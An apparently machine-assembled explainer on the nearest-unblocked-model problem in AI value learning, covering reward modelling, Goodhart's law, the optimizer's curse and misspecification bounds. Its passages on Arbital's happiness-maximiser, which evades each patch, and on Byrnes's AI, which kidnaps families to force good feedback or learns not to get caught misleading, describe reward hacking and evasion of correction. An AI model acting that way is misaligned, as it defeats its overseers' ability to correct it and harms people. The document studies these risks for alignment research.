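# The nearest-unblocked-model problem: how an AI that maximises a learned model of humans can go wrong

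## Learning what people want by modelling them

The nearest-unblocked-model problem is a way an artificial intelligence (AI) could go wrong while learning what people want. The AI fits a *human model*, a learned model that predicts what people choose, say or approve of. It infers from this model what people want, then acts to bring about as much of that as possible. But if the AI chooses the model that scores best at predicting people, that model may be wrong about what they want, or may not represent wants at all. The designers can change the scoring so that this model no longer wins, but the model that then scores best may have the same fault.

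None of this would matter if designers could write human values into a program directly. So far nobody can.

### Why designers turn to learning

People can judge whether an outcome is good quickly and fairly reliably without being able to state the rule they follow, much as they can recognise a cat in a picture. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, start from the same difficulty: users understand the purpose of a task only implicitly. But programs trained on labelled pictures can tell cats from dogs, and Leike and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that a program could learn a user's intentions in a similar way, given enough data. They state this as an assumption and acknowledge that the approach might fail.

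Hand-written objectives have a poor record even for narrow tasks. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In 13 of them, the reward function rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane or not changing lanes, as well as the results of good driving. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian beside it behaves erratically. Most of the reward functions failed the first three of eight simple checks that Knox and colleagues devised, one of which is just whether the function ranks two drives the way people agree on ranking them. The review covers only what specialists did write, so it cannot prove that nobody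 could write something better, but driving is a far smaller subject than human values.

A designer could also train the AI to copy people without learning their values. *What is ambitious value learning?* argues for going further, because even a perfect copy would do no better than people do. An AI that knew what people were trying to achieve could achieve more of it than they do.

### From behaviour to action

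Suppose an AI has a record of what people did: purchases, routes they drove, answers to questions, ratings of the AI's own earlier work. It starts with a family of candidate human models and adjusts their internal numbers until the predictions match the record. In the simplest design, one part of the model stands for what a person believes, another for what the person wants, and the remainder for how the two produce a choice. After fitting, the AI keeps the part for wants and searches for the actions whose outcomes score highest by it. (Some designs change this last step, among them assistance games, in which the AI stays unsure of what the person wants and keeps learning while it acts.)

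The best-established formal version is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In the inverse problem, the learner knows a set of situations, a set of actions, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. It sees a list of situations with the action the person took in each, and it looks for a reward function R that makes those actions sensible. In driving, for example, the situations are the car's positions and orientations on the road, and the actions are movements of the wheel and pedals. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every candidate R and multiplies it by the probability that someone with reward R would have acted as this person did.

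The definition brings two difficulties. First, many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, which *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, a paper that gave several procedures for solving the problem, identifies as the key issue. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Second, as Steinhardt and Evans stress in an essay on the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, nobody ever observes the reward function. A wrong conclusion about what a person wanted may therefore never conflict with the data, as a wrong prediction about their actions eventually would.

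Leike and colleagues define *reward modelling* as learning a reward function, called the *reward model*, from a user's feedback and then training an agent by reinforcement learning to maximise that function. The user only has to evaluate outcomes, which for many tasks is easier than demonstrating how to produce them, so users can train an agent to do things they could not do themselves.

Developers of language models use a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model learns to give the chosen answer the higher score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model built from a 72-billion-parameter language model and calls its score a proxy for quality. The score can differ from quality because a labeller may prefer the more confident answer even when it is wrong, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement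 Learning* (2026) warns. A reward model that fits such choices well learns to give confident answers higher scores.

### The Boltzmann rule and log loss

Inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling both need a rule for how wants turn into choices. Without one, no choice is evidence of anything. The usual rule is the *Boltzmann choice rule*:

P(a) ∝ exp(β·Q(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person picks option a, and Q(a) is how much the person values what follows from picking it. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options turns it into probabilities.

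For example, someone might decide each week whether to buy a lottery ticket, where keeping the money is worth 1 to her and the ticket is worth 0, in arbitrary units. With β = 1, the chance that she buys is e⁰/(e⁰ + e¹), or about 27%. With β = 3, it is about 5%. With β = 0, her wants make no difference and she buys half the time. As β grows without limit, the chance that she buys approaches zero.

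The rule covers much more than shopping. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that it can describe a comparison between two options, a demonstration (a choice among everything the person could have demonstrated), and a person's decision to switch a robot off when she could have let it run. The two-option case is the Bradley–Terry model, which, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), is the standard basis for the reward models of language systems. A reward model combined with this rule is therefore a small human model, because it predicts which answer a person will pick.

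To compare human models one needs a score for *predictive accuracy*, and the standard one is *log loss*. For each choice, take the probability that the model gave to what the person actually did, and then take minus its natural logarithm. The average over n choices is

L = −(1/n)·Σ ln P(aᵢ)

A lower score is better. A model that gave probability 1 to everything that happened would score 0, and one that gave 50% to each of two options every time would score 0.69. The model of the ticket buyer with β = 1 scores 1.31 in a week when she buys and 0.31 in a week when she does not. Even the best model usually has some loss, because people vary. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) states this precisely for pairwise choices by splitting log loss into the randomness in people's choices and the distance between the model's probabilities and those choices. Training can reduce only the distance.

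Log loss can be nearly insensitive to what a person wants, which is what the AI is trying to learn. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days in order to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. To use invented probabilities, if that model gives 99% to "boring task" every day, its average log loss is 0.056, including the heavy penalty for the last day. A rival model that understands the goal but is a little unsure of the details, and gives 94% to the right action each day, has a loss of 0.062, so the model that is wrong about what the person wants scores better. Steinhardt and Evans raise the objection that understanding a person's goal should also improve detailed predictions, which would reverse the result. They call the objection reasonable, but answer that in language modelling, models built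 on linguists' tree structures had performed worse than simpler ones that ignored the structure.

### Mistakes that look like values

People buy lottery tickets, and some drive without seatbelts. Suppose an AI fits this behaviour with a model in which people always do what is best by their own values. The model can't treat either behaviour as a mistake, so it implies that people value lottery tickets for their own sake, and that those who drive without seatbelts either value doing so highly or place little value on staying alive. If the AI took these to be human values and maximised them, it would try to ensure that the future contained many lottery tickets.

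The obvious repair is to let the model include human mistakes, such as laziness, bias and bad forecasting, each with its own adjustable numbers. This has a drawback, which shows up if the ticket buyer buys in seven weeks out of ten. The table uses made-up numbers to compare three models of her, all with β = 1. The "pull" is a bias, such as an exaggerated sense of the odds, that raises her chance of buying but isn't part of what she wants.

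| Human model | Value of ticket | Value of keeping the money | Pull towards the ticket | Predicted chance of buying | Average log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before fitting | 0 | 1 | none | 27% | 1.01 |
| Fitted, no bias allowed | 1.85 | 1 | none | 70% | 0.61 |
| Fitted, bias allowed | 0 | 1 | 1.85 | 70% | 0.61 |

Both fitted models predict her behaviour well, and more weeks of the same data would never distinguish them. One implies that she wants lottery tickets, and the other that she would be better off without them. This is *underdetermination*: several models with different inferred wants fit the same data equally well. Ruling out models that include bias breaks the tie, but if she is biased, it introduces *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumptions built into a human model and how people behave.

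Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of the same trade-off, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last. One learner assumed that Alice was rational apart from random noise. After six days of watching her put the task off, it was very confident that finishing mattered less to her than the tedium. When she did finish, its estimate went back to roughly where it had started, because it could explain the delay followed by the finish only as noise. The other learner allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the present, and it never became confident that she did not care about finishing. It did better, but mostly by staying uncertain, and the programmers had made its job easier by knowing which bias to allow for.

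Nobody has a full list of the errors real people make. A single noise setting, such as β in the Boltzmann rule, can account for random slips but does badly with errors that people repeat. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a replacement for the rule, argues that if the rule cannot explain people's behaviour when their reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the right reward from their behaviour.

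We can call driving without a seat belt a mistake only if we first describe the driver as someone who wants to stay alive, and then notice that the behaviour fits badly with that description. A complete record of the driver's movements would not show which of them were errors.

The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls this way of describing people the *intentional stance*, an idea he had defended earlier. To predict something's behaviour, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its place in the world, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett contrasts this with the physical stance, which predicts from what a thing is made of and the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts that a thing will do what it was designed to do, as one does with an alarm clock. Anything that the intentional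 stance predicts well is an intentional system, "whatever its innards", in the words of *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). Dennett advises starting from the assumption of perfect rationality and revising downwards as needed, but he gives no formula for the revising. He also holds that where people deceive or contradict themselves, the stance may not settle what they want, and there may be no further fact to find. So even an AI that modelled people exactly as they model each other would sometimes find no unique answer. A good predictor also need not take the intentional stance at all, since Dennett allows that super-intelligent Martians might predict people's every movement from particle physics.

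### Goodhart's law

The wants an AI infers are a proxy for people's real wants, and the AI then maximises that proxy. *Goodhart's law* says that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard. The economist Charles Goodhart first made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this happens. In the *regressional* kind, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also picks lucky noise. For example, if goal and noise follow independent bell curves of equal spread, an option that scores 4 above average has a true value only 2 above average, on average. In the *extremal* kind, optimisation pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads low in gales beyond its design limit. In the *causal*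 kind, acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by altering them, which doesn't improve what the students have learned. In the *adversarial* kind, other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy, as in the story of people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional kind as unavoidable with any inexact measure. They add that the harm from Goodhart effects depends on how much optimising power someone applies to the proxy, which is why they think the law matters especially for AI.

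## How maximising one learned human model goes wrong

An AI that learns what people want and then acts on it runs two searches. First, a *learner* searches candidate human models for the one with the best score, such as the lowest log loss. Then an *agent* searches the plans it could carry out for the one that has the highest value under that model.

U(p) is the rating that the chosen model gives to plan p, and V(p) is how much people really want what the plan leads to. The model's error on that plan is E(p) = U(p) − V(p), so an agent that maximises U is maximising V + E, and it sees only the sum. A plan can rank first because people want its results or because the model overrates it, and the agent carries it out either way. Underrating a good plan usually does less damage, because the agent just passes it over.

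The learner tests a model only on choices that people in the record faced, but the agent considers any plan it can think of, and some of those plans may be unlike anything in the record. Badly overrating such a plan doesn't raise a model's log loss, so the learner's search can let through an error that the agent's search then finds.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on risks from AI, calls this tendency Goodhart's curse. According to *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, the agent looks for plans with very high U, and U is unusually likely to exceed V on those plans. This can happen even if the agent is not hostile or looking for loopholes.

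### Nearest unblocked strategy

If designers notice a bad plan in time, they can forbid it, but the agent may then switch to the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. Yudkowsky calls this plan the *nearest unblocked strategy*.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tidies files and tells jokes. As it becomes more capable, it considers more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers catch this and subtract 100 points whenever the AI gives someone heroin, so it plans to use cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it plans to invent one that isn't on the list. They ban it from forcing any mind-altering drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do so, and then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin willingly. After the next patch the AI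 goes back to being helpful, and the problem seems solved. Once it is so capable that nobody can edit it, it thinks of altering human brains to flood themselves with their own opiates.

The replacement plans resemble the banned ones because the ban leaves in place whatever made the banned plans score well. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the behaviour designers ban was probably one that the AI's reward rated highly. Heroin scored well because it produces the feeling of happiness whatever else is going on in someone's life. Cocaine does too, so it still scores well after the patch bans heroin.

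Arbital gives three conditions under which to expect the problem. First, the AI searches for whatever best meets some criterion, so when designers block one answer, the search can land on a similar one. Second, the range of options is too complicated for anyone to list all the neighbours of a bad option, as it is in the real world. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, anyone can check the board and see that banning the centre square leaves no other square that works almost like it. Third, the criterion doesn't fully identify what people value. Chess is complicated too, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers don't have to keep patching what counts as a good position.

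People behave similarly when they expect no penalty for obeying only the letter of a law. If a government outlaws a profitable scheme, people often move to the closest legal one. Arbital concedes that people are a poor analogy for algorithms, but the comparison shows that the pattern can occur outside thought experiments.

Arbital argues that a few bans would not teach an AI the general idea behind them, because that idea is much more complicated than it feels. The set of poisonous molecules, for example, has a very irregular boundary, and a handful of labelled examples would not be enough to specify it. The same is true of "low-value". If an AI did have the full human concept of low value, one instruction to avoid anything low-value would replace all the bans.

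A learned human model might supply that concept. It would rate every plan, so designers would no longer have to list bad plans one by one. But choosing the model is also a search for whatever best meets a criterion, and that search can go wrong in the same way.

### From plans to models

A learner's *selection criterion* is the score it uses to choose among candidate human models. *Blocking* means changing that criterion so that a known bad model no longer scores best. The *nearest unblocked model* is the human model that scores best after blocking. The name comes from the older phrase "nearest unblocked strategy".

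"Nearest" here means next in the ranking. The new top-ranked model doesn't have to resemble the old one, but it often will, because a small change to a model's internal numbers usually changes its predictions only slightly.

Two of Arbital's conditions clearly hold for human models. Fitting a model means searching for one that scores well on a criterion, and a model with billions of adjustable numbers has far too many neighbours for anyone to inspect. People disagree about the remaining condition. It fails if the intended model, whose "wants" people would recognise as their own, is also the best predictor of what people do, because the learner then finds that model at the first attempt and designers have nothing to block.

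Steiner (2019) gives a reason to doubt this in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, an account of his own failed attempts at the problem. Suppose people teach an AI a concept by giving it examples. The explanation that best fits their examples is "the things the humans would give as examples". Because people make mistakes, this differs from the concept they had in mind.

Suppose that a few of the things people label as strawberries are convincing plastic ones. A model of what people label as strawberries and a model of real strawberries agree on ordinary fruit, but only the first correctly predicts the labels on the plastic ones, so it scores better. If the AI then uses that model to produce as many strawberries as possible, and plastic ones are easier to make, it will make plastic ones, whereas with the other model it would produce real fruit.

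Steiner expects the gap to show only when the AI is very smart and operating outside its training conditions. He also doubts that better starting assumptions would be enough, because if an undesirable program reliably fits the data better, the data will eventually outweigh those assumptions. His argument is about what could happen and doesn't establish how often the undesirable program does fit better.

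### An example with four models

Suppose a learner has four candidate models, P, Q, R and the intended model I. The agent can carry out a familiar plan or one of three odd plans, x, y and z. The numbers are invented.

| Human model | Log loss per choice | Rating of familiar plan | Rating of x | Rating of y | Rating of z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.50 | 10 | 100 | −50 | −50 |
| Q | 0.51 | 10 | −50 | 90 | −50 |
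| R | 0.52 | 10 | −50 | −50 | 80 |
| I | 0.55 | 10 | −50 | −50 | −50 |

The intended model, I, is right about every plan, and each of the others is wrong about exactly one. The learner first keeps P because it has the lowest loss, and the agent carries out x. P rates x at 100, but its true value is −50. The designers block P, so the learner keeps Q and the agent carries out y, which Q rates at 90 but which also has a true value of −50. They block Q, so the learner keeps R and the agent carries out z, which R rates at 80 and which has the same true value. They block R, so the learner keeps I and the agent carries out the familiar plan. Over the four rounds, people get a total value of −140, whereas the familiar plan would have given them 40 if the agent had carried it out every time.

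A test on the familiar plan could not have warned the designers, because all four models rate it at 10. A test of predictive accuracy could not have warned them either, because it favours the wrong models. Based on the losses, P assigned a probability of about 61% to what people did on a typical choice, and I assigned about 58%. More data of the same kind makes this worse. Over 1,000 choices, a gap in loss of 0.05 per choice adds up to 50, so the recorded choices are e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as probable under P as under I. A Bayesian learner that began with equal odds would be practically certain of P.

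Blocking eventually works here because only three bad models ranked ahead of the intended one. If the designers could see each plan before the agent acted, they would reach I without any harm. In a large learned model, though, many settings might have losses between 0.50 and 0.55. The designers also don't know which model is I or what its loss is, so they can't tell when to stop. The agent behaves well after they block R, but it would also behave well under a bad model whose highest-rated plan it had not yet found. The AI in the happiness story has periods like this between patches.

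Designers could ban plan x and leave P in place. With these numbers that would be enough, because x is the only plan P gets wrong. In a richer world, a model that overrates x would probably overrate similar plans too, which brings back the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Designers could also penalise a whole class of models, if they can describe the class without also ruling out I.

### Why a larger search makes it worse

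A real agent has to find the odd plans that the example supplies, and the more plans it considers, the larger the errors it will come across.

The statistics of this are well understood for a simple case, in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest one is too high on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect, which is a case of regressional Goodhart's law.

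Suppose that every plan is truly worth zero and that the errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then entirely error. It averages 0.85 with three plans and about 2 with 30, according to the textbook passage that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. With a thousand plans it averages 3.24, and with a million 4.86. This error grows slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, so going from a thousand plans to a million makes it only one and a half times as large.

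The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that a naive estimate of what a choice will bring is too optimistic, but the choice itself isn't necessarily bad. If all the errors in the ratings have the same spread, and nothing else is known about the plans, the plan with the highest rating is still the best bet.

The inflation also shrinks when some plans are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for a choice among three options in their correction to the original paper. When the options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85. When their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, and the person picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07, and they pick the best option 98% of the time. So if the errors were all alike and good plans were much better than bad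 ones, the curse would make an agent somewhat too hopeful but have little other effect.

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value can go wrong when a model's estimates are much less accurate for some plans than for others. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and the estimates of those have a standard deviation of $100. On average, the highest estimate is about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 90% of the time, even though none of its estimates is biased.

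Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a view formed in advance of how good such options tend to be, and to give noisier estimates less weight. Suppose the agent's prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of $20. It should then cut the $96 estimate to $3.70, because that estimate is so noisy, and the $12 estimate only to $11.90. This reverses the ranking, so the agent picks a good action.

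This works if the agent knows how noisy each estimate is. Arbital objects that a very wide search would tend to pick out plans whose noise the agent had underestimated, or flaws in the prior. The objection is especially strong for models of humans, because their errors are hard to measure. A firm that forecasts sales can compare old forecasts with actual sales to learn how large its errors tend to be, but an AI cannot do the same for its estimates of what people want, because nobody observes what people want.

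### Why unfamiliar plans carry larger errors

Errors in a human model are likely to be largest on plans unlike anything in its data. Suppose the data cover homes in winter, with thermostats set between 15 and 21 °C, where people usually turned the heating up when they could afford to. A model in which comfort keeps rising with temperature could predict those choices very well, and so could one in which comfort peaks at 23 °C and then falls. An agent that controls the heating and maximises comfort according to the first model will run the boiler as hot as it can go.

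Errors grow with distance from the data even when a model has the right general form. For example, a straight line might be fitted to 100 noisy measurements spread evenly between 0 and 10, where the true relationship is also a straight line. The uncertainty in the fitted line's height is about 33 times as large at 100 as at 5, because a small error in the slope adds up over the distance. If the true relationship bends beyond 10, the data put no limit on the error.

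This is the situation in Arbital's ten-action example. Familiar plans have modest ratings with small errors, while unfamiliar plans could have almost any rating. Most unfamiliar plans will get poor ratings, but the agent only needs one with a very good rating. As it searches more widely, unfamiliar plans make up a growing share of those it considers, so the top-rated plan is increasingly likely to be one of them.

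Errors in the model do damage when they differ from plan to plan. If the model overrates every plan by the same amount, however large, the order of the plans stays the same and so does the agent's choice.

### When more optimisation lowers the true value

A larger search raises the chance of a bad choice, but it doesn't necessarily leave people worse off. Whether it does depends largely on how common extreme errors are.

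Suppose that a model's rating of a plan is the plan's true value plus an error. True values follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors, except that one plan in 100,000 has an error between 50 and 150. An agent that considers a thousand plans has a 99% chance of finding none with these large errors, in which case its top-rated plan has a rating of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. An agent that considers a million plans will find about ten. Its top-rated plan has a rating of about 140, nearly all of it error, and a true value near zero, which is no better than the average for a plan picked at random.

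Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. They write the learned reward as true value plus error, and study how the average true value of plans whose reward exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The result depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of the true value, and its tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value of these plans falls back to the average for all plans, because a very high reward is almost always due to one huge error. If instead extreme errors are rare enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of these plans rises without limit as the threshold rises.

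Kwa and colleagues also study training from human feedback, in which developers penalise a language model for moving far from the model they started with, because the learned reward is more reliable near the data it came from. Developers measure this distance with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models behave identically and grows as their probabilities move apart. Kwa and colleagues show that when the error in the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a model can get arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, with no gain in true value. It behaves as before nearly all the time, but very occasionally produces an output whose learned reward is far higher than its true value.

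Kwa and colleagues state several limits to these results. A model can earn its reward in this way, but many other models would also score highly, and training may not arrive at this one. The good result for rare errors requires the errors to be independent of true value, which they think is probably false in practice. When they measured the scores of existing reward models, most looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but they warn that future reward models may be different.

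Their bad case also leaves people no worse off than if the AI had not optimised at all, whereas in the example with models P, Q and R, people do end up worse off. For this to happen, a plan has to raise its rating at the expense of something people want. An AI might choose such a plan if its reward function leaves out part of what matters. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible to increase expected reward while expected true reward falls. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a geometric explanation of why optimising an imperfect reward past a critical point lowers true performance, and they often saw this decline in simulated environments.

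### When learning works too well

In the arguments so far, the learner overrates a plan by mistake. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built along the lines of the brain might behave, thinks much of the danger comes from learners that work well. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) considers a hypothetical AI with two learning processes that never stop. One learns how the world works and finds plans that fit the AI's current desires. The other adjusts those desires so that they predict the AI's reward more accurately.

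Suppose that the reward depends partly on people's feedback. Early on, the AI might want to be useful, since useful work tends to earn good feedback. But usefulness and good feedback are not quite the same, and the second process, which shapes the AI's desires, keeps closing the gap between what the AI wants and what earns reward. In Byrnes's example, the AI could end up kidnapping people's families to force them to give it good feedback. This is *specification gaming*, in which an AI exploits errors and edge cases in the objective it received. The planning process finds the option of kidnapping, and the second process makes the AI want what kidnapping would bring. More training makes the problem with the AI's desires worse, because the reward itself is flawed.

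Byrnes thinks it is too crude to stop adjusting all of the AI's desires at a set time, before they fit the reward too closely, because the AI may not learn the intended desire first. For example, it could learn "don't be misleading" or "don't get caught being misleading". Both rules require the AI to model what the other person believes, so he doubts that the good one is simpler. He expects the AI to learn the bad one first, because people get annoyed when they catch it misleading them.

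Freezing a desire early would also bring back the problem of judging unfamiliar plans. Suppose designers fixed "human flourishing" as what the AI wants. That concept is a loose set of associations, and an unfamiliar plan may fit some of them and clash with others. A person would think about the plan from several angles and notice how they felt about it. Byrnes argues that an AI without human social instincts could not do this, and so might extend the concept in ways that people would find badly wrong.

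One commenter on Byrnes's essay replies that current language models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions they picked up in training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar point, and says that many cases that seem unfamiliar are not, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. He thinks a really new situation would be a harder test. His own argument rests on reasoning about a kind of AI that nobody has built, and he admits that his expectation of blatant failures is partly a hunch.

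### Whether anyone would build such an agent

All of this concerns an AI that searches hard for the highest rating. In a comment on Arbital's entry about unblocked strategies, the researcher Paul Christiano largely agrees with the argument, but he thinks reasonable people are unlikely to build a system that maximises some goal minus a list of exceptions, because it would so plainly fail. He expects them to look for designs that don't maximise an explicitly defined goal, such as an agent that takes the actions a person would approve of. Yudkowsky replies that once someone worked out the details, such an agent would probably turn out to be maximising something over a rich set of options, and the exchange leaves the question unresolved.

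The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related argument in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. He accepts for the sake of argument that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a world with almost nothing that people value. But he thinks developers should aim for AIs that follow instructions and refuse to do things like resist shutdown. Such an AI could have strange motives and still be safe, as long as it reliably refused the dangerous options it actually encountered. He concedes that an AI with even some long-term goals might still find the nearest strategy that its refusals don't rule out.

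## The case that an accurate human model is enough

Designers could also keep an agent that maximises and improve its human model. In the example with models P, Q, R and I, the trouble began because three wrong models predicted people better than the intended one. If models that predict people better were usually also more accurate about what people want, designers would seldom have a bad model to block. They would mainly need more data and a better account of how people make mistakes, and researchers know how to work on both.

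### A bound on the error

The main mathematical support for this view comes from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). They ask how wrong an AI can be about what a person wants if its human model is only slightly wrong. They represent the person's wants as a list of numbers, θ, which might include how much the person values a lottery ticket. For any θ, a human model gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner assumes one such model, often the Boltzmann rule, and picks the θ with the lowest log loss. This estimate is written θ̃, and the person's real wants are written θ*.

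They measure the human model's error with the KL divergence. For a single situation this is

KL = Σ P*(a)·ln(P*(a)/P̃(a))

Here P*(a) is the real probability that the person takes action a, and P̃(a) is the probability under the assumed model when someone has given it the person's real wants. The result is the extra log loss per choice that comes from using the assumed model instead of the true one. Hong and colleagues average it over the situations the person meets, and prove that

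average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c)·(average KL)

The left-hand side is the squared distance between inferred and real wants, averaged over the records the person might have produced. Halving the human model's error also halves the upper bound on this average.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that a single value of θ fits the record best under the true human model. Hong and colleagues call this assumption rather strong, but make it to set aside underdetermination, which they see as a separate problem. The second is *strong log-concavity*, which means that the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if making chocolate more valuable to someone has made them less likely to choose vanilla, raising its value further cannot make vanilla more likely again.

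For a long record, such a bound follows from the shape of the log loss. Under the assumed model, log loss is lowest at θ̃ and curves upwards on either side, so at θ* it is higher by at least c/2 times the squared distance between θ* and θ̃. The loss at θ* equals the lowest loss that any model could achieve plus the KL divergence, so it exceeds the loss at θ̃ by at most the KL divergence. The squared distance is therefore at most 2/c times the KL divergence.

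In the ticket example, a ticket is really worth 0 to the buyer and keeping the money is worth 1, but a bias of 1.85 makes her buy in 70% of weeks. A model with her real wants but no bias predicts 27%, and the KL divergence is 0.40. With c at about 0.2, the bound allows an error of up to 2.0 in the value of a ticket, and the learner's actual error is 1.85. If her bias were only 0.2, she would buy in 31% of weeks and the KL divergence would be 0.004. The learner would then estimate a ticket's value at 0.2, which is wrong but well below 1, so it would correctly conclude that she would rather keep the money.

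The KL divergence in the bound, however, depends on how well the model would predict her choices from her real wants, and nobody can measure that without knowing those wants. Predictive accuracy is not a substitute, because the fitted model with no bias has no extra log loss and is still wrong about what she wants. The bound therefore supports work on how wants lead to choices, but a falling log loss doesn't show that this work is succeeding.

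The bound can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues apply it to a person who has false beliefs about the effects of their actions, and find that the KL divergence is at most a fixed multiple of the error in those beliefs. With the settings of their simulated grids (five actions, rewards of up to 4, and future rewards losing 2% of their value per step), that multiple is 100,000.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

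Hong and colleagues also prove a result that seems to contradict the bound. It applies where actions vary continuously. For any assumed model, any record and any limit on the model's error, however small, they construct a person whose behaviour stays within that limit in every situation. Yet the learner's squared error about this person is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a point between 0 and 1. She gets more out of low points if θ is near 0 and more out of high ones if it is near 1. The AI sees her pick the point 1 and infers that θ is close to 1. In fact her θ is almost 0, but for people with θ below 0.001, the odds of picking a point in one tiny stretch around 1 are a billion times what the assumed model implies. If the stretch is narrow enough, this hardly changes her behaviour overall, so the KL divergence is tiny. But the one choice the AI saw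 falls inside that stretch.

Both results can be true because the bound averages over all the records a given person might produce, while Hong and colleagues start from one record and design a person to fit it. A real person with this quirk would almost never pick a point in the tiny stretch, so nearly all her records would lead the AI to the right answer. The quirk also breaks log-concavity, because her behaviour changes abruptly as θ crosses 0.001.

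Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist. That seems right, since ordinary human biases did not develop to fool a particular learner. But log-concavity can also fail in less contrived cases. They describe a grid of nine squares in which moving up is the best action when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They warn that someone who relied on the bound where log-concavity fails could make a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.

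### Tests on simulated and real people

To test more natural biases, Hong and colleagues simulated people crossing three small grids. A goal was worth 3, a nearer stopping point was worth 1, and the squares between them included lava. On 30% of moves, the person went in a direction they hadn't chosen. The learner inferred the value of the goal from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, and others gave too little weight to the future. In all three grids, when the KL divergence was small, the error in the inferred value was small too, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

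They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from 10,000 observations of a simulated player who misjudged the engines' power or was still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a human model that played almost perfectly and gradually mixed in more of the imitation program. As the model played more like the people, the estimate of the pad's position inferred from it improved, and a small model error never produced a terrible estimate.

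This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the "want" was a single number that the experimenters already knew, and because they improved the model by moving it straight towards the true behaviour. A learner that only tries to lower its log loss may get the wants wrong, as one did with the ticket buyer.

### Does the distance between wants measure the right thing?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring the error as a distance between lists of numbers. That distance is small between two people with exactly opposite but very weak wants, even though they rank all plans in opposite order. It is large when one person's wants are a thousand times as strong as another's but otherwise the same, although an agent would do the same for both. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that runs from 0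 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically.

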